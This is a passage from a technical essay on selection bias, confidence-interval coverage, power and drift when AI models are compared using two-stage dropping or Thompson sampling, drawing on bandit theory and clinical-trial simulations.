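The leader's score is inflated more when there are more candidates, because the highest of many scores tends to owe more to luck than the higher of two. If all the candidates truly pass 50% of items and get 100 runs each, the top score is too high by an average of 2.8 points with two candidates, 4.2 with three, 5.1 with four and 7.1 with eight. Another 300 runs for the leader reduce each of these errors to a quarter of its size, which leaves the leader of eight 1.8 points too high.

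Published results agree with this calculation. Graf and colleagues report the selection bias in units of √(2σ²/n), which is 7.1 points here, so their values of 0.399 for two equal treatments and 0.895 for six correspond to 2.8 and 6.3 points. Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*, simulated six equal treatments with two stages of equal size. They found that the winner's pooled average was too high by 0.89 standard errors, compared with 0.90 from the formula.

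Their simulation also shows that having one good candidate among many does not remove the bias. When one of the six was truly better than the rest by 1.5 first-stage standard errors (7.5 points in the example), the winner's bias fell only from 0.89 to 0.64.

With several candidates, dropped models can score too high as well as too low. Among eight equal models, the seven dropped ones score 1.0 point too low on average, but the runner-up scores 4.3 points too high because it was also lucky in the first stage. After the second stage, the leader's pooled score averages 51.8% and the runner-up's frozen score 54.3%, so the developer would see its chosen model fall behind a rejected one that is equally good. This already happens with four equal models, though the gap is very small. It would be wrong to conclude that the developer had dropped the best model, or to correct every dropped model's score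 upwards.

Some trials drop treatments over several stages to avoid losing a good one too early. Bowden and Glimm (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*, simulated designs that went from several treatments to two or three and then to one. These designs picked the best treatment more often than two-stage designs that used the same number of patients for the selection. The advantage was slight with three starting treatments and clearer with five or six.

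But the bias of the winner's score can be larger when the losers are dropped one at a time. For three equal treatments and stages of equal size, the winner's pooled average was too high by 0.377 of the standard error of a single stage. With 100 runs per stage, that is 1.9 points after 300 runs. Dropping both losers after the first stage and giving the winner the same 300 runs in total would reduce the bias to 1.4 points. When the second loser is dropped later, the choice relies on the winner's first 200 runs, so only 100 new runs are left to dilute the luck. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, quote "the better the selection, the worse the bias" as an earlier summary of this trade-off.

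The error is large enough to make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. When Bowden and Glimm started with eight equal treatments, the winner's usual 95% interval lay entirely above the true value in 13% of repetitions, instead of the expected 2.5%.

### Shared items and finite benchmarks

So far, every run has used an independent item. Developers more often give all candidates the same items, which makes their scores rise and fall together. If the first 100 items happen to be easy, both models benefit, so only luck that they don't share can affect which one leads and gets chosen.

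If ρ is the correlation between two models' results on the same item, the selection error becomes σ√((1 − ρ)/(πn)). Suppose ρ is 0.7, which means that two models that each pass half the items get the same result on 85% of them. The error then falls from 2.8 points to 1.5, and the reported gap between two equal models averages 3.1 points on first-stage scores and 1.9 on pooled scores.

Testing both models on the same items also changes which comparison is more accurate. The pooled comparison uses the leader's results on 400 items and the dropped model's on 100, so the two scores no longer depend on the same mix of easy and hard items. For two equal models, its typical total error, from bias and noise combined, is 4.7 points. Comparing them on just the 100 items that both attempted has a larger bias but a typical total error of 3.9 points. This second comparison has the smaller total error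 whenever the correlation is above 0.5, so adding the leader's extra runs can make the measured gap less accurate.

On a finite benchmark, the leader's score is exact once it finishes every item, however lucky it was early on, provided each model always gives the same result on a given item. Suppose the benchmark has 400 items, both models would pass 200 of them, and the dropped model attempted only 100. If each model began with its own random 100 items, the dropped model's score is too low by 2.4 points on average. This is slightly less than 2.8 because the sample covers a quarter of the benchmark. If both began with the same 100 items and their results have a correlation of 0.7, the average error is 1.3 points.

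The leader's score is exact only as a score on this benchmark. It still overestimates how the model would do on new items of the same kind, by the same 0.7 points as before if the first-stage items were separate. If a model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, its score also still reflects some luck, because finishing the benchmark once does not average that luck out.

### How Thompson sampling compares

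Thompson sampling produces the same pattern without dropping models at a set point, because a model that starts badly gets fewer runs. The two-stage rule is a useful approximation, but it differs from Thompson sampling in three ways that affect the size of the errors.

After many runs, Thompson sampling is less severe than the two-stage rule. Suppose A and B have had 100 runs each and A leads by 5.6 points, which is the average lead when the models are equal. The probability that A is better is then about 0.79. The two-stage rule would drop B, but Thompson sampling would give it the next run about one time in five. B has a reasonable opportunity to recover until it trails by nearly 12 points, when its chance of getting the next run falls below 5%.

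Thompson sampling can also be much harsher, because it starts shifting runs almost immediately. If A has passed 7 of its first 10 items and B only 4, B's chance of getting the next run is already about one in ten. Two equal models can easily produce such results. By the same formula as before, the selection error after 10 runs each is 8.9 points, far larger than after 100 runs. B will still get occasional runs, so its error may shrink, but with a small budget there may be too few of them to correct its score.

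The last difference is that the leader's number of later runs depends on its results. Graf and colleagues calculated the greatest bias that this dependence allows. For two treatments and a control group of fixed size, it is equivalent to 3.4 points in the example, compared with 2.8 if there is no second stage. To reach it, a rule would have to stop testing a lucky leader and keep testing an unlucky one indefinitely. Thompson sampling does roughly the opposite, since a lucky leader gets more runs, which bring its score back down.

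In the two-stage design, the leader's 300 new runs were certain to happen once the developer had chosen the leader, so their average is unbiased. No part of the Thompson sampling record is quite like this, because a few failures at any time can send the next runs to a rival. Averaging only the later results therefore reduces the effect of early luck but does not guarantee an unbiased score.

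## Proofs about confidence intervals under Thompson sampling

A biased score does less harm if its confidence interval is wide enough to allow for the bias. Under standard Thompson sampling, the usual interval works in long tests when one candidate is clearly the best. When two or more candidates tie for best, the interval contains the true value too rarely, and running a longer test does not help. Two changes to Thompson sampling make the usual interval work when candidates tie, but they require more runs on weak candidates.

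### What the usual interval assumes

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a model's measured mean. The standard error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and N is the model's number of runs. The figure 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. If m is the measured mean, μ is the true mean and N is a constant, the standardized error √N × (m − μ)/σ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96.

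Under Thompson sampling, the number of runs a model gets, N, depends on the same scores that determine its mean score, m. Later runs correct early bad luck less often than early good luck, so the standardized errors can be skewed, with more large negative values than a normal distribution would produce.

In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei found a condition, now called stability, under which the normal curve still applies. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) state it for bandits in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*. An allocation rule is stable if every arm has a non-random number n* such that, as the test gets longer, n* grows without limit and the ratio N/n* approaches 1, where N is the number of times the arm is used. The number n* can differ between arms and depend on the unknown pass rates. The developer does not have to know it, but it has to be the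 same in every repetition of the test.

The reason this is enough becomes clear if one splits the standardized error into two factors:

√(n*/N) × (sum of the chance errors in the model's runs) / (σ√n*)

Stability brings the first factor close to 1. The second factor divides by a constant instead of a random number. Each run's chance error averages zero whatever happened earlier, and a version of the central limit theorem for such sequences makes this factor approximately normal. N still depends on the scores, but too weakly to matter in the limit.

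### When one candidate is clearly the best

Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, works out how the run counts behave for a version of the rule with normal posteriors. Each candidate's draw comes from a normal distribution centred on its measured mean, with standard deviation σ/√N. If a candidate's true mean is Δ below the best, its number of runs in a test of T runs settles near

2σ² log T / Δ²

where log is the natural logarithm. Lin Fan and Peter Glynn had proved this for two arms in 2022.

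A rough argument gives the same formula. Once the best candidate has many runs, its draws hardly vary. The weaker candidate then gets a run only if its draw lands about Δ above its mean, which is Δ√N/σ standard deviations. This has probability roughly exp(−NΔ²/2σ²), so the wait for its next run is about exp(NΔ²/2σ²) runs. The waits grow so fast that the last one takes up much of the test. Setting this last wait equal to T and solving for N gives the formula. Luck can make any one wait several times longer or shorter, but N barely changes because it depends only on the logarithm of the waiting time.

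The best candidate gets nearly all the other runs, so its count settles too. The usual interval is therefore correct in the limit for every candidate worse than the best, and for the best candidate if no other ties with it. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, checked this by simulating a 10,000-run test 10,000 times, with two candidates whose means were one standard deviation apart. The weaker candidate's run count clustered around 2 log T, or about 18 for T = 10,000.

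For pass/fail scores with pass rates near 50%, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, an enormous gap between AI models. With a gap of 15 points, the formula gives the weaker model about 205 runs in a test of 10,000, or 133 in a test of 400. With a gap of 5 points and 400 runs, it gives about 1,200, three times the total. A test that short is far from meeting the theorem's conditions, and its run counts may behave more as they do when the models are tied.

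### When candidates tie

In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) studied two equally good candidates with pass/fail scores and the Beta posteriors described earlier, and proved what happens in two extreme cases.

If both models always pass, then after *a* runs on A and *b* runs on B, the posteriors are Beta(*a* + 1, 1) and Beta(*b* + 1, 1). A's draw is higher with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2), so the model with more runs is more likely to get the next one. An early imbalance therefore tends to persist. At the end of the test, every possible split is equally likely, from no runs on A to all of them.

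If both models always fail, then after a runs of A and b runs of B, the probability that A gets the next run is (b + 1)/(a + b + 2). The model with fewer runs is more likely to get the next one, so A's share of the runs approaches one half.

For pass rates between 0 and 1, Kalvit and Zeevi used simulations with 10,000 runs and 20,000 repetitions. The distribution of A's share seemed to approach uniform quickly as the pass rate rose from zero. Halder and colleagues cite the uniform result as if it covered any two pass/fail models with equal pass rates, but the proof covers only models that always pass.

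Han proved a more general result for Thompson sampling with normal posteriors. When several candidates tie for best, their shares of the runs approach a random split, not a fixed one, and the distribution of that split depends only on how many candidates are tied.

More data does not help because the leader's advantage and the noise shrink at the same rate. With two candidates, the probability that A gets the next run is

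Φ( (m_A − m_B) / (σ√(1/N_A + 1/N_B)) )

where Φ is the normal-curve area defined earlier and the denominator is the standard error of the measured difference. For tied models, the numerator is pure noise, and its typical size is also about one standard error. A lead of one standard error gives A the next run with probability 0.84, whether the models have had 200 runs between them or 20,000. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, use this calculation to explain the instability: the noise that enters the final score also steers the later runs.

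Halder and colleagues ran a second simulation with two equally good candidates, again with 10,000 runs and 10,000 repetitions. The share of runs going to one of them looked roughly uniform between 0 and 1. If the share were uniform, one of the two models would get less than a tenth of the runs in about one test out of five.

### How often the interval misses at a tie

Halder and colleagues plot the coverage of the usual intervals when candidates are tied, and it is below the target at every confidence level they tried. In Han's simulations of two tied candidates, the middle 95% of standardized errors lies between −2.57 and 1.90, instead of −1.96 and 1.96. Interpolating between Han's simulated percentiles suggests that the usual 95% interval contains the true mean about 90% of the time. The interval lies entirely below the true mean in nearly 8% of repetitions and entirely above it in about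 2%, whereas each figure should be 2.5%. This excess of underestimates is consistent with the negative bias of the scores. The figures are much the same for three to six tied candidates.

These percentiles also give a corrected interval. For two tied candidates, it should run from 1.90 standard errors below the measured mean to 2.57 above it. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two limits.) Han simulated tests of 20,000 runs with two or three tied candidates and reports that the corrected intervals had valid coverage, while the usual intervals had coverage well below the target for the tied candidates. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, so the coverage figures are uncertain by 2 or 3 points. The correction also requires knowing which candidates are tied, which the developer is usually trying to find out.

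False alarms increase too. Yan and Zhong simulated three equal candidates and tested whether the first was better than the third, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Under standard Thompson sampling, more than 5% of repetitions produced a false alarm.

### Why close contests matter most

Two models almost never have exactly the same pass rate, but these problems can also arise when the rates are merely close. Kalvit and Zeevi point to simulations of other versions of Thompson sampling in which each model's share of the runs stays random for gaps up to about σ/√T. With 400 runs and pass rates near 50%, that is 2.5 percentage points. Even if the developer split the 400 runs equally, the standard error of the measured gap would be 5 points, so the developer could not tell such models apart. The results for ties are therefore a reasonable guide whenever the gap is too small to detect with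 the available runs.

A release decision depends most on the error margin when candidates are close, which is also when the usual interval is least reliable. Nobody needs a precise interval to choose a candidate that leads by 40 points, but a 3-point lead could be noise.

Some other allocation rules do better. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that a standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is stable even at a tie. Like lil'UCB, this rule adds an allowance for uncertainty to each measured mean. With two equal candidates, each one's share of the samples approaches one half, but very slowly. However, Praharaj and Khamaru proved that many refined UCB rules are unstable, including MOSS, which reduces the allowance for well-tested candidates to keep regret low. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) also notes that many widely used adaptive rules are unstable, and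 that unadjusted intervals then contain the true value less often than they should.

Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) give a general reason for this in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They measure instability by the largest standard deviation of any candidate's run count, and prove that a rule's worst-case regret multiplied by its worst-case instability is at least a constant times T^(3/2), unless its regret is so high that it hardly learns. A rule with the lowest possible worst-case regret must therefore have erratic run counts in some contests. This trade-off is harder to manage in a clinical trial than in testing AI models, where the developer loses little by accepting more regret.

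### Two ways to stabilize Thompson sampling

Halder and colleagues propose widening the posteriors. Their rule, Stable Thompson Sampling, multiplies the variance of every draw by a factor γ that grows slowly with the length of the test. A candidate's draw then comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance γσ²/N. (The papers set σ to 1. The formulas here restore it.)

At a tie, this divides the leader's advantage in the formula for the next run by √γ. If γ is 10.4, A gets the next run with probability 0.62 instead of 0.84 when it leads by one standard error. As γ grows, this probability approaches one half regardless of the noise, so each tied candidate's share of the runs also approaches one half. Halder and colleagues proved that the rule is stable with any number of candidates, provided no more than two tie for best. They also simulated four candidates with means of 1, 1, 0.5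 and 0, using 10,000 runs and repeating the simulation 10,000 times. Coverage was close to the target for all four candidates at confidence levels from 75% to 99%.

Yan and Zhong removed the limit on ties by proving that the rule is stable with any fixed number of tied candidates if γ grows without limit, however slowly, and γ(log T)²/T shrinks to zero. Their proof tracks how far the tied candidates' shares are from equal. If all the measured means were right, a candidate with more than an equal share would have draws that vary less and, with three or more tied, would be less likely to have the highest draw, which would move the shares back towards equality. Errors in the measured means move the shares apart, but the average size of that effect is at most proportional to 1/√γ.

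Yan and Zhong also analyze a second rule, which leaves the variance alone and adds a bonus to each draw:

bonus = σ√(2β log T / N)

Here β is another slowly growing factor. The bonus is larger for candidates with fewer runs. In a test of 400 runs with σ = 0.5 and β = 7.8, a candidate with 100 runs gets a bonus of 48 percentage points and a candidate with 50 runs gets 68. This gives the less-tested candidate a 20-point advantage in the next draw, usually enough to overcome its bad luck. This rule is also stable with any fixed number of tied candidates.

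Under both rules, weaker candidates get more runs. The last column of this table uses a gap of 15 points, σ = 0.5 and a test of 10,000 runs. It sets γ and β to (1 + log log T)², about 10.4 here, as Yan and Zhong did in their main simulations.

| Rule | Runs on a weaker candidate, in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 2σ² log T / Δ² | 205 |
| Wider posteriors | 2γσ² log(T/γ) / Δ² | 1,580 |
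| Bonus | 2βσ² log T / Δ² | 2,120 |

The extra runs on the weaker model all add to regret, but many of them are useful to a developer who wants to measure the gap between the two models. With 205 runs on the weaker model and the rest on the better one, the standard error of the measured gap is about 3.5 points. With 1,580 runs on the weaker model, it falls to 1.4 points. The extra runs are wasted only if the weaker model is so far behind that the size of the gap doesn't matter, and a developer with many such candidates would waste runs on each of them.

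Yan and Zhong's simulations are consistent with this. In their main example, three of the six candidates tied for best. Under standard Thompson sampling, the usual 95% interval had coverage clearly below 95% at every test length they tried. Under both altered rules, coverage was close to 95%. In the test for a difference between two candidates, the altered rules kept the false alarm rate near 5% and detected real differences more often than standard Thompson sampling did. When γ or β was raised further, regret increased but coverage improved only slightly.

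### What the proofs leave open

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of runs grows without limit, and their conditions are far from met at a few hundred runs. With T = 400 and γ = 7.8, the quantity γ(log T)²/T is 0.7, when it should be close to zero. For a gap of 15 points, the formula for wider posteriors gives the weaker model 680 runs, more than the 400 in the whole test. The term 1/√γ, which limits how unequal the tied candidates' shares can be, falls only from 0.36 at 400 runs to 0.28 at a million. The rules may still work well in short tests. At 3,200 runs, Yan and Zhong's standardized errors were much closer to the normal curve under the altered rules. This evidence comes from simulation, however, and a developer with a smaller budget should simulate its own test before relying on the intervals.

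The proofs also assume draws from normal distributions and chance errors that follow the same distribution for every candidate. Pass/fail scores violate the second assumption, because a model that passes 90% of items has less variable results than one that passes 50%. Han lists a full account of stability for pass/fail scores as an open problem. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) simulates a different stabilized rule on pass/fail arms with pass rates of 90%, 30% and 10%. Coverage was close to the target for all three, but this was over 100,000 runs and with an obvious winner.

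None of the theorems covers a rule that drops candidates permanently. In the two-stage example of the previous section, each of two equal models ends with either 100 or 400 runs, depending on luck. No single n* fits both, so the rule is unstable. The usual 95% interval still has 95% coverage there, because selection makes misses on one side more common and misses on the other side rarer by the same amount. When a model is dropped, its interval lies below its true pass rate about 4.9% of the time and almost never above it. This balance depends on having only two equal models, and it fails with eight, as Bowden and Glimm's simulation showed.

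Stability also does not make an interval for the chosen winner valid. Yan and Zhong's results apply to a candidate, or a pair of candidates, that the developer names before the test. If four equally good models each get the same large number of runs, the allocation is as stable as possible, but the 95% interval for the highest scorer contains its true pass rate only about 90% of the time. With eight models, this falls to about 82%. Stopping the test early because of the results raises a similar problem, since the theorems assume that T does not depend on the results. Reweighted and anytime-valid intervals do not require a stable rule, though Praharaj and Khamaru note that anytime-valid intervals are often much wider.

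### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that none of this affects the posterior. The probability of a complete test record is a product of two factors for each run: the probability that the rule picked that candidate, given the earlier results, and the probability that the candidate then passed or failed. The first factor doesn't depend on the unknown pass rates, so it cancels out of the posterior. A candidate with pass rate p, s passes and f failures therefore contributes p^s × (1 − p)^f, as it would under equal allocation.

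Kher and colleagues rely on this for their adaptive choice of prompts and contrast it with interval methods that need a fixed sample size. The same argument applies to dropping and stopping, as long as those decisions use only the recorded results. If staff stop testing a model because of something they noticed but did not record, the first term may depend on the pass rate.

This is a strong argument, and it comes with a guarantee. If the candidates' true pass rates were drawn from the developer's prior before each repetition of the test, the 95% posterior intervals would contain the true values in 95% of repetitions. This would also hold for the chosen winner's interval, without any correction for the selection.

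But the guarantee is an average over all the pass rates in the prior, and coverage can be lower at particular values. For example, under the rule that Halder and colleagues simulated, the posterior for each candidate is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ/√N, so its central 95% is identical to the usual interval. Its coverage is therefore also about 90% when the candidates are tied.

Low coverage at ties hardly affects the Bayesian average because most priors give near-ties little probability. Under independent uniform priors, two pass rates are within 2 percentage points of each other only 4% of the time. A developer comparing successive versions of one model will see near-ties far more often, so the developer's real error rate could be higher than the prior implies.

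A prior that treats the candidates as related is more realistic, and it also corrects much of the winner's luck. In the earlier example of four models that each truly pass 70% of items, the top score after 100 runs each averages 74.7%. A uniform prior lowers this estimate only to 74.2%. Suppose instead that the developer knows from earlier versions that models of this kind usually pass around 70%, give or take about 3 points. A Beta(140, 60) prior expresses this and carries as much weight as 200 earlier runs with 140 passes. The leader's estimate becomes

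(140 + 74.7) / (200 + 100) = 71.6%

so about two thirds of its lucky excess disappears. The same prior helps a model that Thompson sampling neglected after a bad start. If it passed only 10 of its 20 runs, its raw score is 50%, but its estimate is 150/220, or 68%.

The correction is only as accurate as the prior. If a new training method produces a model with a true pass rate of 80%, and the model passes 80 of its 100 runs, the same calculation gives an estimate of 73%. If the neglected model's true pass rate is only 50%, the estimate of 68% makes it look almost as good as the others. More runs would correct both errors, but Thompson sampling gives few runs to a model that seems weak, so a poor prior can distort that model's estimate for a long time.

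## Simulated clinical trials: misdirected allocation, power and drift

Most of the theorems so far describe tests with a very large number of runs. Biostatisticians have also simulated trials of about 70 to 650 patients, which is closer to the number of runs a developer can use for one comparison. In these simulations, Thompson sampling sometimes gives most of the patients the worse treatment, and it often makes a comparison of two treatments less likely to detect a real difference. It is also vulnerable to drift, a change in success rates during the trial that is unrelated to which treatment is better.

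### When the worse treatment gets more patients

Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients and two treatments, whose true success rates were 25% and 35%. They repeated each trial 10,000 times and counted how often the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one.

| Allocation rule | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Trials with over 20 more patients on the worse one | Average successes |
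|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Tempered, fixed | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Tempered, increasing | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Square-root target | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |

The tempered rules, which Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed in 2007, pull Thompson sampling's probabilities towards one half. If q is the posterior probability that A is better, A gets the next patient with probability

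q^c / (q^c + (1 − q)^c)

Setting c to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and 0 gives a coin toss. The fixed version uses c = ½, which reduces a probability of 0.83 to 0.69. The increasing version starts near 0 and reaches ½ at the end of the trial, so it hardly reacts to the earliest results. The square-root rule aims to divide patients in proportion to the square roots of the treatments' success rates, which here puts about 54% of patients on the better treatment.

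The 6.9% for coin tossing is due to chance, since 200 tosses come up heads at least 111 times about that often. A developer can avoid this imbalance by giving each model exactly 100 runs.

Thompson sampling also produces far larger imbalances than coin tossing. In the worst 2.5% of trials, the better treatment got 86 patients or fewer under coin tossing and 9 or fewer under Thompson sampling. With the Thompson sampling split, a developer would be judging its best model on 9 runs or fewer.

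Equal allocation needs 654 patients to detect this difference 80% of the time. With that many patients, the worse treatment got over 65 more patients than the better one (again a tenth of the total) in 4.2% of trials under Thompson sampling and 0.5% under coin tossing. The risk also falls when the treatments differ more. Once the better treatment's success rate was above about 40%, coin tossing misdirected patients more often than any of the adaptive rules did.

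Robertson and colleagues also cite a figure of up to 43% from Thall's group. *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) reports 43.1% for two treatments that both succeed 25% of the time. Neither treatment is worse, so this is only the chance that a particular one gets over 20 more patients than the other. By symmetry, a gap that large in either direction occurred in about 86% of trials. This fits the earlier result that Thompson sampling splits its runs almost at random between tied candidates. For success rates of 25% and 35%, the paper reports 13.8%, nearly the same as Robertson and colleagues found, even though its simulations used a different prior and allowed trials to stop early.

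Starting with a short period of equal allocation, called a burn-in, helps. When Thall and colleagues allocated the first 20 patients equally, the 13.8% fell to 8.4%, with almost no effect on the chance of detecting the better treatment.

An allocation rule that rarely misdirects patients at one pair of success rates can do so much more often at another. The randomised play-the-winner rule, which makes a treatment more likely to be used again after each success, misdirected patients in only 1.1% of simulated trials at success rates of 25% and 35%. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on their review, that this rises to 14.2% at rates of 75% and 85%. Simulations with low success rates are therefore not a reliable guide for a developer whose models pass most test items.

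### Frequent checking and bias

Thall and colleagues also measured how much each design exaggerates the difference between treatments. These simulated trials had at most 200 patients, and the treatments' true success rates were 25% and 35%. In most of the designs, they checked the results after every patient and ended the trial as soon as the posterior probability that one treatment was better exceeded 99%. In one design, which used equal allocation, they checked only after 50, 100, 150 and 200 patients.

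| Design | Average estimates | Gap overstated by | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, constant checking | 19.6% and 34.8% | 5.2 points | 162 |
| Equal allocation, constant checking | 22.3% and 38.7% | 6.4 points | 134 |
| Equal allocation, four checks | 24.3% and 36.0% | 1.7 points | 180 |

Equal allocation with constant checking overstates the gap even more than Thompson sampling does. Thall and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from comparing the treatments continuously, not from adaptive allocation. (Elsewhere the paper describes Thompson sampling as having by far the largest bias, which its own table contradicts.)

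The estimates also show the opposing effects that Shin and colleagues described. With equal allocation, early stopping raises the better treatment's estimate and lowers the worse one's. Thompson sampling lowers both, so the better treatment's estimate ends up almost right and the worse one's ends up over 5 points too low.

Besides checking less often, the design with four checks stops only if there is enough evidence that one treatment is better by at least 20 points. Its trials also last longer, which gives early luck more time to average out. The table therefore can't isolate how much of the improvement comes from checking less often. It does show that a developer who stops a comparison as soon as one model is ahead cannot remove the bias by switching to equal allocation.

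Constant checking also caused many false positives. When both treatments succeeded 25% of the time, the trial declared one of them better in 18% of repetitions under Thompson sampling and 24% under equal allocation. With four checks, the false positive rate was 5%.

### Power with two candidates

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Thompson sampling usually reduces power in a two-way comparison because the measured gap can be no more precise than the score of the less-tested candidate.

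In the 654-patient trial, Thompson sampling assigned an average of 461 more patients to the better treatment than to the other, a split of about 558 to 96. A trial with that split fixed from the start would have about 54% power by the standard formula, compared with 80% for an equal split. Restoring 80% power would take about 1,210 patients. Robertson and colleagues add that the randomness of an adaptive split reduces power further.

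More extreme allocation rules lose more power. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 36 studies, cites a simulated trial with 116 patients that used the Gittins index, a rule designed to maximise the number of successes. The rule assigned 88% of patients to the better treatment, but the trial's power was 23.7%, compared with 90.0% under equal allocation.

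Equal allocation is not always the most powerful choice, however. If σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single run for the two candidates, the variance of the measured gap is

σ₀²/N₀ + σ₁²/N₁

Moving one run from the first candidate to the second raises the first term by about σ₀²/N₀² and lowers the second by about σ₁²/N₁². The variance is smallest when these two changes are equal, or N₁/N₀ = σ₁/σ₀. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives more runs to the candidate with more variable results. For pass/fail scores, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at a pass rate of 50%.

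Suppose two models have pass rates of 95% and 70%, and the developer has 400 runs to divide between them. Neyman allocation gives 271 runs to the weaker model and 129 to the stronger one. The standard error of the gap is then 3.4 points, compared with 3.6 for an equal split and 7.3 if 90% of the runs go to the stronger model. Neyman allocation gives more runs to the worse candidate whenever the two pass rates add up to more than 100%. Robertson and colleagues describe this as an ethical problem in medicine, but it does no harm when a developer is comparing AI models.

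The gain over equal allocation is small here, and it is almost zero at pass rates of 25% and 35%, where the best split is 52 to 48. The developer also has to estimate the pass rates during the test to aim for the right split.

*A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly a letter from 2011, compares the number of patients that different rules need for 80% power. At success rates of 20% and 35%, equal allocation needed 219 patients, the square-root rule 210 and a tempered form of Thompson sampling 218. At 40% and 65%, the same rules needed 97, 93 and 102.

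Tempering appears to remove nearly all of the loss, but these figures probably make the tempered rule look better than it is. A fixed 2:1 split sent almost the same share of patients to the better treatment and needed 240 patients in the first case. A likely reason is that the ordinary significance test gives too many false alarms under this kind of rule, which also makes real differences look easier to detect. A commentary printed with the letter warns of these false alarms.

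### Power with several candidates

Adaptive allocation is more useful when there are several candidates and some are very poor. But if the developer wants to compare the new models with the one already in service, the existing model also needs many runs.

Suppose the current model and three new ones share 400 runs, and each passes about 70% of items. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the gap in pass rate between the best new model and the current one is 6.5 percentage points. If these two get 150 runs each and the other two get 50 each, it falls to 5.3. If the best new model gets 300 runs and the current one only 30, it rises to 8.8. Unrestricted Thompson sampling can easily produce a split this uneven, since it treats the current model as one more candidate.

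Simulation studies differ on how much adaptive allocation helps. Wathen and Thall (2017) simulated five-arm trials and found that several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal allocation to select superior treatments. *Worth Adapting?* (Lee, Chen and Yin, 2012) found that equal allocation generally needs fewer patients for the same error rates. Robertson and colleagues reply that the multi-arm studies critical of adaptive allocation tested only variants of Thall and Wathen's rule. They cite other simulations with three treatments, in which a rule designed to preserve power raised it by 2 to 4 percentage points. In two further studies, Bayesian adaptive allocation had more power than designs that drop treatments in stages, provided only one treatment worked.

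Some of the better results seem to come from protecting the control group, the patients on the existing treatment. *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2017) simulated a three-arm trial with 100 patients in which one treatment succeeded 57.5% of the time and the control and the other treatment each succeeded 30% of the time. Its allocation rule gave the control at least a one-third chance of getting each new patient. The rule had about the same power as equal allocation, roughly 80%, and produced 13% to 16% more successes.

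A 2025 guide, *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, gives similar advice. It suggests that fixed or only mildly adaptive allocation may be better for trials with two arms. With more than two arms and a common control, it may be better to give the control a fixed, relatively high share of participants and adapt the allocation among the other arms.

### How drift creates a false lead

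So far, every candidate has had a constant success rate. In a real trial, later patients may be healthier than earlier ones, and in an AI test the items might run from hard to easy. Equal allocation protects the comparison from such changes by giving each candidate the same share of the early runs and of the late ones, a balance that adaptive allocation does not guarantee.

Suppose two models are equally good. Both pass 50% of the first 100 items and 70% of the next 100, which are easier. Each model gets 50 runs in the first half. A few lucky passes then lead the allocation rule to favour A, which gets 80 of the remaining 100 runs. Leaving out the lucky passes themselves, to isolate the effect of drift, the average results are:

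| Model | Harder half | Easier half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 50 | 56 of 80 | 81 of 130 (62.3%) |
| B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 20 | 39 of 70 (55.7%) |

The models do equally well in each half, but A finishes 6.6 points ahead because more of its runs came when the items were easy. An adaptive rule will then give A more runs, which strengthens the false lead if the items keep getting easier.

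If the items get harder instead, the favoured model gets too many of the hard ones and looks worse than it is. If the pass rates of the two halves were swapped, A would finish 6.6 points behind B. An adaptive rule would then start to move runs back to B, so the bias from a downward trend tends to correct itself, though not necessarily in time.

A larger budget makes the false lead look more convincing. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, the gap would still be 6.6 points, but its standard error would fall from 7.3 points to 2.3, so A would appear significantly better in an ordinary test.

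Drift also weakens the Bayesian argument that the allocation rule does not matter, because the usual posterior assumes that each candidate has a constant pass rate. If that assumption is wrong, the posterior can assign a high probability to a difference that does not exist.

### False alarms under drift

Villar and colleagues simulated 100-patient trials of two equally good treatments, updating the allocation after every 10 patients. Both success rates started at 30% and rose steadily, by up to 24 percentage points over the trial. They ran 5,000 trials for each setting and tested for a difference at the 5% level.

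| Allocation rule | False alarms with no trend | False alarms with a 24-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | About 5% | About 5% |
| Square-root target | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | About 5% | Almost 25% |

The forward-looking Gittins index is a randomised version of the index rule described above. Its false alarm rate is 5% without drift because Villar and colleagues adjusted its significance test to give that rate. Drift barely changes the false alarm rate of the square-root rule, probably because the rule never moves far from an equal split, so both treatments get similar shares of the early and late patients. In trials with three arms, the rule with a protected control group also kept its false alarm rate near 5%.

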